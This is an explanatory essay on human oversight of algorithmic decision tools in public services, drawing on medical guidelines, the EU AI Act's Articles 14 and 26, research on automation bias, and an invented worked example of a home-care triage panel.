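In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appoints committees of clinicians and other specialists, with at least two lay members who have been patients or carers or who represent them. The lay members have the same standing as the rest. They can point out, for example, that patients care more about being able to work than about a small improvement in a blood test. Each committee reviews the research, publishes a draft for comment and then settles the recommendations. Two lay members can't represent every patient, and clinicians may still dominate the discussion. Timmermans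 and Epstein add that bias can also arise because drug companies may pay for both the evidence and the committee members' own research.

Many organisations that write guidelines use GRADE, a method that an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. A panel first rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start with a high rating, which the panel lowers if, for example, the trials were badly run, contradicted one another or studied different kinds of patients from those the guideline covers. Observational studies usually start low, though a very large effect can raise the rating.

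The panel then decides how strongly to recommend a treatment. It considers the certainty of the evidence, how far the benefits outweigh the harms, how much patients' preferences vary and, often, what the treatment costs.

| | Strong recommendation | Conditional recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What informed patients would want | Almost all would choose the recommended option | Most would choose it, but many would not |
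| What the clinician should do | Normally follow it | Help the patient reach a decision that fits their own values |
| How to interpret a departure | The clinician should have a specific reason | Often a normal result of the patient's choice |
| Use as a measure of quality | Often suitable | Unsuitable as a simple target |

Prompt antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis would normally merit a strong recommendation. A drug that slightly lowers the risk of a stroke but causes unpleasant side effects might merit a conditional one, even if good trials have measured both effects precisely, because patients could reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

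NICE expects professionals to take its guidelines fully into account, but not to apply them regardless of the patient's needs and wishes. A doctor who departs from one because of an allergy, another illness or an informed refusal should record the reason. The record protects the patient and lets a colleague or a court examine the decision. Since 2004, British general practitioners have been paid partly by results under a scheme that lets them exclude some patients from the calculation, such as those who decline a treatment or could not safely take it. Doctors therefore don't lose money for a justified departure, although they could misuse the exception to hide poor care.

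Guidelines often leave clinicians more freedom than intended. Timmermans and Epstein report that guidelines have had little effect on clinical decisions. Doctors treating depression tried new drugs on individual patients to see who responded. Cancer specialists switched between research protocols depending on what they thought a patient needed, and clinicians treating diabetes adjusted the guidelines to what each patient could manage. These studies show that doctors adapt standards for understandable reasons, but not that their patients did better as a result.

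### Where the comparison with AI fails

A housing office could borrow several of these practices by asking applicants to help write the rules, marking some recommendations as conditional and letting caseworkers depart from a rule if they record the reason. But caseworkers would still find it harder than doctors do to judge when a departure is justified.

A guideline usually sets out its evidence, so a doctor can see that the trials excluded people over 80 and treat a patient of 85 differently. Many AI tools provide a score without an argument the user can examine. The caseworker may not know whether the tool was trained on data from families like the one in front of her, or which facts raised or lowered the score.

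The caseworker can therefore easily count the same fact twice. For example, she might move a family up because it has a baby, thinking the tool missed this, when it has already given the family extra points for the baby. A doctor can usually check whether a guideline already allows for a patient's kidney disease, but a caseworker can make the same kind of check only if the tool shows which facts it used and roughly how much they mattered.

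A guideline's recommendation is for a type of patient, so the doctor obviously still has to apply it to the individual. An AI tool's result for a named applicant is based only on what is in the data, and may be the average for people with similar forms. Because the result is for a named person, it can look as if someone has already considered that person's circumstances.

A tool's confidence score does not correspond to a GRADE rating either. The score may indicate, based on past cases, how likely an answer is to be correct. A strong recommendation also depends on evidence that the action helps people and on a judgement that almost all of them would want it. A tool could predict with 95% confidence that a family will still be homeless in a month, but that is not evidence that moving them to a hostel across the city is the right response. A panel of caseworkers and applicants could decide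 in advance which of the tool's recommendations should count as strong, but the tool cannot determine this from its confidence score.

Doctors can usually also tell when a guideline has changed, because the new edition carries a date and an explanation. But a supplier may update an AI model without the caseworkers noticing any difference on their screens. If the new version handles recent evictions better, overrides that used to correct an error may start to introduce one. The office would then have to measure *w* again, and until it did, even its most experienced caseworkers would be relying on what they had learned about the old version.

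## Human oversight: what the rules require and what happens in practice

When a supplier changes the housing tool, someone at the office has to notice and decide whether caseworkers can still rely on the ranking. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier to build a tool that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the office to find people able to oversee it. Both duties start in December 2027 for such tools, so almost everything known about human oversight comes from systems that were not subject to them.

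### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". At the housing office, each of the five would depend on both organisations.

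| What overseers must be able to do | What the company could build | What the office would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Error rates for different groups, alerts about unusual rankings | Training, and time to look into the alerts |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the file before the ranking | Feedback on rankings that staff wrongly accepted |
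| Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons for each ranking | Caseworkers who know local housing conditions |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override function and a log | Permission to use it without a penalty |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop function that keeps the files intact | Another way to process that day's applications |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on liability, describes Article 14 as a capability standard, meaning that the law requires a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. The paper adds that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can. An inspector can see that a caseworker is at the screen, but not whether she would recognise a bad ranking.

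The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool and suspend it if there is reason to think that, even when used as instructed, it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The office must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. But the article leaves the office free to organise its own resources, and it sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file.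 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume that an organisational chart is enough to document their oversight.

### A necessary step or a supervisor

"Human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision can be made without her, she is a necessary step, which they compare to a gate. If the system produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them, she is a supervisor, which they compare to a switch.

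Suppose the housing tool drafts rejection letters. A caseworker is a necessary step if she must approve each letter before it goes out, and a supervisor if letters go out after 24 hours unless she objects. The two arrangements look similar on an organisational chart, but if she were off sick for a week, no letters would go out under the first and all of them would go out under the second.

The EU's older data protection rule depends only on the first kind of involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The rule has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. On the wording alone, Article 22 would not apply to the office if a caseworker approved every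 letter without reading it, and applicants would lose these rights. Baum and Laux therefore think Article 14, which requires effective oversight, can protect people better.

This comparison slightly understates the protection Article 22 offers. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A housing ranking that caseworkers almost always follow might qualify by the same reasoning. Article 22 also gives rights directly to the person concerned, whereas Article 14 sets requirements for how a company designs a product.

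A caseworker can hold both roles, since she decides each case and is the person most likely to notice when the tool goes wrong. Baum and Laux accept that an office may have nobody else, but they warn that someone who has to keep the process running may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many decisions. They also ask whether the person could have reached her judgement without the system. A caseworker who reads the file before seeing the ranking could have. After three years of thinking about applicants in the tool's categories, she may find it harder to judge without them, even when she overrides a ranking.

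When a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people can set limits beforehand, for example by barring the tool from placing any family that is sleeping outdoors in the bottom half of the ranking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops this approach for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and argues that it is compatible with Article 14. Setting a limit counts as oversight in Baum and Laux's sense only if the office also checks how the limit works and revises it.

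### The draft standard

JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to VDE, a German engineering association, one standard was at first meant to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the German edition of the draft came out on 7 August 2026, priced from €105.20, and that the public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October.

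The draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These can include a public agency that builds a system for its own use, but an office that buys a finished tool is not the main audience.

The draft's table of contents, which DIN publishes free of charge, shows how the committee approached the subject. The provider starts by identifying risk scenarios and the time available to react. The draft then distinguishes retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It sets separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. Other headings cover overload, the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, training material and testing for automation bias. The two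 clauses on automation bias take up less than a page, while biometric identification takes up more than two.

By mid-November, DIN's project page listed no stage after the draft. The Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Under the exceptional procedure for late AI standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee defers comments on the draft to the next version if the enquiry is positive and the final vote is skipped. If this applies to prEN 18229-3, a caseworkers' union that pointed out a serious gap in September could still see the standard published with that gap.

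Until harmonised standards are ready, providers can use other guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written an interim guideline on Article 14. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

### What the product cannot contain

Article 14 lets a provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The draft standard's clause on deployer measures has headings on the conditions for using them and on "limitations on residual risk". The committee apparently wants to stop companies from dealing with a dangerous fault by telling customers to watch out for it. That would be an improvement, because a warning in the manual costs a company much less than a redesign.

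The provider cannot hire a second caseworker for the office. It can write that staff should spend ten minutes on each file, but the office may still give them four. Article 26 requires the office to follow the instructions for use, so an inspector could at least enforce a clear number. However, a provider that wants to sell its tool as a time-saver has little reason to include a specific time.

Tests with rested volunteers in a quiet room would also reveal little about an office where caseworkers have 60 files to finish by five o'clock. The Commission's checklist directs standards towards the product and away from an operator's competence or resources, which makes this gap between test and working conditions harder to close. Its section on biometric identification, however, has a heading on reviewers' competence, probably because Article 14 requires competence there.

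Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, ask how the law and technical standards should share the task of regulating human oversight. They note that the Court of Justice reserves essential rules, which involve political choices, for the legislator, and that scholars include questions of fundamental rights among these. By that test, a standards committee can specify how an override function works, but the legislator should decide how much of a professional's time a rejected applicant is entitled to, because that decision concerns rights and public money. The legislator has instead left it to the deployer.

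Providers may lack information too. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for providers of hiring software. Many are hard to answer when the software relies on another company's language model, because the law entitles the provider only to a summary of the technical documentation that the model's developer must prepare for the authorities. The recruiter then has to interpret a score that the software's provider cannot fully explain.

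### Workers who noticed the errors

The best field evidence for human oversight comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused a tool to miscalculate some of the risk scores it displayed, which run from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with them.

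The workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score that misstated the risk, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The fault was accidental, so the workers were not on their guard as they might have been in an experiment. However, the corrected score only estimates risk, and following it does not guarantee the right decision for a child.

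*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions from the same hotline and included interviews with the staff. It is the source of the finding that workers more than halved the algorithm's racial disparity in investigation rates. The algorithm's disparity is an estimate of what would have happened if the county had followed the algorithm alone, which it never did.

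The workers knew what the caller had just reported, while the score was based on the family's past records. Many overseers lack this advantage. A caseworker who sees only the facts that the housing tool has already used would find it much harder to spot the tool's errors.

### Advice that people should have rejected

Results are more worrying in experiments where people have little independent information. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some of the advice came from a system that discriminated and some from one designed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice. In interviews, participants put their company's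 interests before fairness, which suggests they might not have corrected the discrimination even if they had noticed it.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an American experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased towards one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters, but the Joint Research Centre's professionals did no better at telling biased advice from fair advice.

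Officials don't always defer to algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, which found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually cautious because they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

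In medicine, wrong advice can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to assess its output critically. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. The group that received correct advice scored 85%, and the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

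Part of that gap exists because correct advice helps, and the trial had no group without AI for comparison. Still, these doctors had the training that a hospital would probably cite as proof of compliance. Under Article 14, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, but the trial suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection. Showing staff how often they accept wrong rankings in their own work might help more, though the office would first have to identify the wrong rankings.

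### Losing the skill to disagree

People may also become worse at judging cases after working with a good tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

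Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of six percentage points in such a short time is striking. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also became busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors could miss more adenomas for that reason alone. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but it needs to be tested in a randomised trial.

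Article 14 may have a problem that good design cannot fully solve. The law relies on people who can work without the system, but using the system may weaken that ability. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which observed that automation leaves people with the harder part of a job and less practice at it. To keep caseworkers in practice, an office could have them judge some files every week without the tool's ranking. This would slow the queue slightly but also produce independent decisions against which to check the tool.

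### Whether a better tool makes overrides harmful

The case for letting people overrule AI might seem to disappear as AI improves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results, is the most cited evidence for this. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Adding people reduced performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination outperformed both when the people were better.

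In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This doesn't follow from the meta-analysis, which compares each human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, not with outcomes before the model improved. Suppose caseworkers are right in 70% of cases, a new tool in 90% and the two together in 85%. The combination is five percentage points less accurate than the tool but 15 points more accurate than the caseworkers alone. The meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

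There is more support for the narrower claim that people often fail to get the full benefit of a better tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. When all the relevant facts are on the page, as in this test, a doctor who rejects the model's answer will usually make the result worse.

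Staff who manage a housing queue or work on a hospital ward may have information that the tool lacks. A more accurate tool leaves them fewer mistakes to correct, but their overrides become harmful only if they fail to become more selective, or if the errors they introduce do more harm than those they remove. The Allegheny workers were somewhat selective. A tool that is more accurate on average can also remain inaccurate for a small group, such as people who have just left prison, and overrides in those cases may still help.

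How well human oversight works depends heavily on how the work is divided between people and AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read all the images as usual. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected and 44% fewer readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in the final results that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial shows that radiologists can keep the final decision without losing the benefits of the tool, but it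 had no group with AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists' disagreements with the AI helped.

A person can also decide first and have the AI then check for mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes and warned them of possible errors. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped to run the study and had an interest in a good result. The arrangement is still promising, because the clinicians had to form a view before they saw the model's feedback.

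### Responsibility without control

Naming a human overseer can also protect the organisation more than the public. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things the evidence suggested they could not do. He argued that such policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies "shirk accountability". For example, if a ranking harms someone, the managers can say a trained caseworker made the final decision.

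Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch, and her lapse was serious. But Uber had designed her job around watching a car that rarely needed help, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

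The law gives injured people little help in holding anyone other than the operator liable. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some evidence about AI systems easier to obtain, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal was flawed because it excluded systems in which a human played a role, and so encouraged organisations to claim that a human was involved.

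A caseworker should still be held responsible for a careless decision. She could not reasonably blame the software if she had time to read the file, could see why the tool ranked the family low and was free to change the ranking. But if she had four minutes, no explanation of the ranking and a manager who punished overrides, most of the responsibility belongs to the people who set those conditions. An investigator would need records of caseloads and override policies, as well as the log of user actions, to tell these situations apart.

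### Making oversight workable

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for judging in advance whether the conditions for effective oversight are in place. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign and train people for it, and it measures effectiveness by the reduction in harm. Overseers need the relevant information to monitor a system, and they must be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available.

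The framework also divides oversight into layers. A caseworker corrects a single ranking, a technical team looks for patterns across many, and a compliance officer checks that the office follows the law. This partly answers the objection about missing information, because someone who sees all the decisions might notice that the tool is unfair to families with foreign names, which no caseworker can tell from 40 files a week.

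Reading a random sample thoroughly also helps with workload. Suppose caseworkers spend four minutes on each of 1,000 files, or about 67 hours in total. In the same time, they could read 100 randomly chosen files for 40 minutes each. If the tool is wrong in a fifth of cases and thorough readers find every error, they would correct about 20 mistakes and learn roughly how often the tool fails. A quick look at all 1,000 files would reduce errors further only if it corrected over 20 more mistakes than it introduced. About 180 of the 200 wrong rankings would remain after the thorough sample, so the office would also have to let applicants ask for a review and use what it learned to fix the tool.

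Organisations can easily undermine human oversight with the wrong incentives. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. The opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A caseworker with a daily target of 60 files has a similar temptation to rely on AI, and a reminder about automation bias does not reduce the workload.

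Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people shared the formal duty of oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. This is useful, but the trials tested whether organisations could complete the template, not whether oversight then prevented more harm.

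Under Green's stricter proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then get democratic approval before adopting it. The housing office could test its oversight by having caseworkers handle past files at their normal pace, some with deliberately wrong rankings. If they accepted nearly all of the wrong rankings, the managers would know before signing the contract that a caseworker's approval would protect hardly anyone from the algorithm's mistakes.

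## Combining the three: a worked example and its difficulties

Managers can plant errors in a test to learn how often caseworkers accept a wrong ranking, but they still have to decide which errors are worst and how many the office can tolerate. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 lets the provider set its own limits. Standards bodies could set the limits instead, or require providers to supply the facts that deployers and affected people need to decide for themselves.

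### Disclosure instead of a fixed answer

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, recommend disclosure. They argue that standards bodies lack the political legitimacy to decide what fairness requires and usually avoid the question anyway. When ISO planned ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, one of its committees wanted a text that auditors could certify companies against. An advisory group that included businesses, unions and campaigners objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, and ISO published guidance without requirements. ISO's 2021 report on bias in AI similarly lists ways to measure fairness without defining it.

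Laux and colleagues want standards to require "ethical disclosure by default" so that such questions are not left to the provider. A standard would specify which tests a provider has to run, what it has to document and who can ask for the results. The material could include tests for bias, explanations of the model, descriptions of the training data, impact assessments and records of the provider's own ethical decisions. Deployers, affected people, organisations acting for them, lawyers and regulators could request it. Local decision-makers would then decide which trade-offs are acceptable. The proposal follows the example of EU equality law, where judges rarely apply a fixed numerical threshold and decide case by case what equality requires.

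A single accuracy figure is not enough for such a decision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Across the whole population, a program that never detected melanoma could score about the same. A hospital needs separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms, from patients similar to its own. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standard on accuracy to prescribe procedures and let providers decide how much error is acceptable. Under ethical disclosure, the hospital would see both error rates at several settings and choose which setting to use.

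Fixing the choice centrally would spare small agencies a task they may not have the staff for. It would also make results easier to compare, a main aim of the common metrics and assessment procedures in *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). But the central body would need to represent the people concerned, and most of the experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation in European AI standards. Even a more representative body would be deciding about uses it had never seen. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts fundamental rights with product safety because whether a system violates someone's rights depends heavily on the context.

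Some recent proposals combine a central minimum with a local choice. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) does this for robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. The share of robustness tests that a system has to pass is

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ).

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the largest drop from it that the deployment's documentation declares tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a benchmark or a harmonised standard. Suppose the provider claims 94%, the tolerable drop is six percentage points and the floor is 85%. The system then has to pass at least 88% of the tests. If the declared drop were 15 points, the floor would apply and the system would still need 85%. Software can check the arithmetic, but a person has to judge whether the written justification for δ is sound.

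Disclosure helps only if the provider measures what people care about. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants created 47 criteria for judging whether an AI system was fair. Only 15 directly used existing measures of fair outcomes, while 18 were new criteria about the fairness of the procedure. A provider could therefore disclose every existing outcome measure and still not address many of the participants' criteria.

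Laux and colleagues also warn that front-line staff may take the blame when standards leave hard questions to them. Their own proposal carries some of this risk, because an agency that receives 200 pages of test results becomes responsible for understanding them. The agency needs people with the authority to decide and someone who can explain the results to them.

### What the home-care panel decides

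The following case and its numbers are invented. A city agency receives 1,000 applications for home care every six months, or about eight per working day. A company offers a tool that estimates the probability that an applicant needs help within days. If the tool flags an application, a caseworker visits within two days. Other applicants may wait three weeks.

The city council gives the decision to a panel of six applicants or recipients of care, four family carers and five caseworkers. The panel has its own budget for an analyst, who explains the company's test results. It approves the tool for deciding whom caseworkers visit first, but rules out using it to refuse care, set hours of care, look for fraud or appraise caseworkers.

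The panel also has to decide how much worse it is to miss an urgent case than to make an unnecessary urgent visit. After a long discussion, it settles on five times as bad. Some members object to putting a number on this at all. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that such a weight assumes one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which is ethically controversial. The panel partly accepts the objection and takes the gravest cases out of the calculation. Anyone who reports having no food or essential medicine gets a visit the same day, whatever the tool's estimate.

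For everyone else, the ratio gives a threshold, by the same reasoning as for overrides. Let *p* be the probability that an application is urgent, and count an unnecessary visit as one unit of harm. The tool should flag the application when the average harm of leaving it, 5*p*, exceeds that of flagging it, 1 − *p*, which means

*p* > 1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17%.

Suppose the tool gives 50 applicants a 60% probability of having an urgent case, 100 applicants 30%, 200 applicants 10% and 650 applicants 2%, and that these estimates are right on average. Then 93 of the 1,000 applicants have urgent cases.

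| Applications the tool flags | Number flagged | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 60% | 50 | 63 | 20 | 335 |
| Those at 30% or more | 150 | 33 | 90 | 255 |
| Those at 10% or more | 350 | 13 | 270 | 335 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 907 | 907 |

The 17% threshold produces the second row, which has the lowest total. In this example, any ratio between about 2.4 and 9 would lead to the same flags, so a member who wanted three and another who wanted eight have less reason to argue. Real estimates are spread more evenly, so the exact ratio would matter for some applicants.

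Even at the best threshold, 90 of the 150 flagged cases are not urgent. Caseworkers need to know this beforehand, or they may conclude after a few weeks that the tool is broken. The threshold also depends on the tool's estimates being accurate. If 40% of the applicants to whom the tool gives a 10% chance of being urgent actually are urgent, it leaves many people waiting whom the panel wanted it to flag.

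A threshold has to fit the law and the budget too. *Better Together?* (2025), one of the first randomised evaluations of people working with an algorithm in child protection, describes an agency that cannot investigate every report with a high predicted risk and must by law investigate some with a low one. In the home-care agency, 150 flags would require about six urgent visits a week. If staff can manage only four, a third of the flagged applicants will wait longer than the panel intended. The agency should tell the panel about such a limit before the vote, because more staff might help applicants more than a better ranking.

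### What every case has in common

The rest of the procedure is the same for every caseworker, and the agency could take much of it from published standards. Before the launch, the company tests the tool on last year's applications and reports missed cases and false alarms separately for groups such as people who live alone. The agency logs each estimate, decision and override. Caseworkers practise on old files, some with wrong estimates. If an applicant appeals, a second caseworker reads the file within two working days without seeing the estimate.

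The panel also sets an error rate above which the agency must stop using the tool. In each six-month period, staff phone 200 unflagged applicants, chosen at random, soon after they apply. If the tool works as tested, about eight of them will be urgent cases. If staff find a 17th, taking the rate above 8%, the agency suspends the tool. The panel chose 8% because that was the share of urgent cases among people whom caseworkers left waiting in the year before the agency adopted the tool, so a higher rate suggests that the tool is doing worse than the method it replaced.

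With 200 calls, there is less than a 1% chance that the agency would suspend a tool that works as tested. If the rate of urgent cases among unflagged applicants tripled to 12%, the agency would suspend the tool about 19 times in 20. But if the rate only doubled, the agency would keep using the tool more often than not. A larger sample would detect smaller changes, but each call takes time from someone who could be visiting applicants.

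During a suspension, caseworkers go back to ranking applications themselves, so they need to stay in practice. Reading the appeal files helps them do this.

### How overrides change the rule

Caseworkers may move an unflagged applicant up if they write one sentence explaining why. To move a flagged applicant down, they also need a colleague's agreement. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper on groups that make their own rules, observes that rules sometimes have to be breakable so that people can show the need to change them.

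Medicine has a well-developed version of this idea. In 2009, American clinicians introduced standardised clinical assessment and management plans, or SCAMPs, for conditions where doctors lack good evidence or treat similar patients very differently. A committee starts with a treatment pathway it considers sound, but not necessarily the best. Doctors may depart from the pathway but should record why. Statisticians collect the reasons and results, and the committee reviews them at least twice a year and revises the pathway.

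*Standardized clinical assessment and management plans revisited* (Farias, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for patients with an enlarged aorta in which doctors followed the advice on genetic referrals only 20% of the time. The committee limited the advice to patients with worrying signs, symptoms or a family history, and adherence rose to 75%. In another plan, for a heart muscle disease, doctors saw patients more often than the pathway recommended. The committee found that this was because parents and doctors were anxious, so it kept the rule and explained to doctors how the disease usually develops. About half of all departures from SCAMPs had no good justification, so frequent departures from a rule are a reason to investigate it but not enough reason to change it.

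Suppose that in the first six months, the home-care caseworkers move up 40 of the 850 unflagged applicants. In 24 of these cases, they explain that the relative or neighbour who looks after the applicant has fallen ill. The form records only whether the applicant has a carer, and the tool treats having one as a sign of lower urgency. Two reviewers from another office read all 40 files without seeing the tool's estimates or the caseworkers' decisions. They judge 18 of the 24 cases to be urgent, but only two of the other 16.

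The panel can't base a rule on those 24 files alone, because caseworkers picked them out. Its analyst looks for every unflagged application that mentions a sick carer and finds 36, including the 24. The reviewers judge 21 of the 36 (58%) to be urgent. This is far above the 17% threshold, so the panel adds a question to the form asking whether the carer can continue for the next month. The tool now flags anyone who answers no.

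Applied to the same 1,000 applications, and leaving out the random phone calls, the change looks like this:

| | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 33 | 90 | 255 |
| With the caseworkers' 40 overrides | 13 | 110 | 175 |
| With the new rule and the other 16 overrides | 10 | 119 | 169 |

Most of the improvement came from the caseworkers, before the panel changed anything. The new rule finds three more urgent cases but also leads to nine more unnecessary visits. It also means applicants no longer depend on having a caseworker who reads the notes closely.

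The other 16 overrides did slightly more harm than good by the panel's weights, since the two urgent cases count for ten units of benefit and the 14 false alarms for 14 units of harm. One more urgent case among them would have reversed the result, so the panel takes no action on them until the next review.

Regular reviews are useful even if nobody changes the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that warned staff when a patient's isolation did not match the infection. In April 2023 staff suddenly began to override it much more often. Technicians found no fault in its logic. Interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 around that time.

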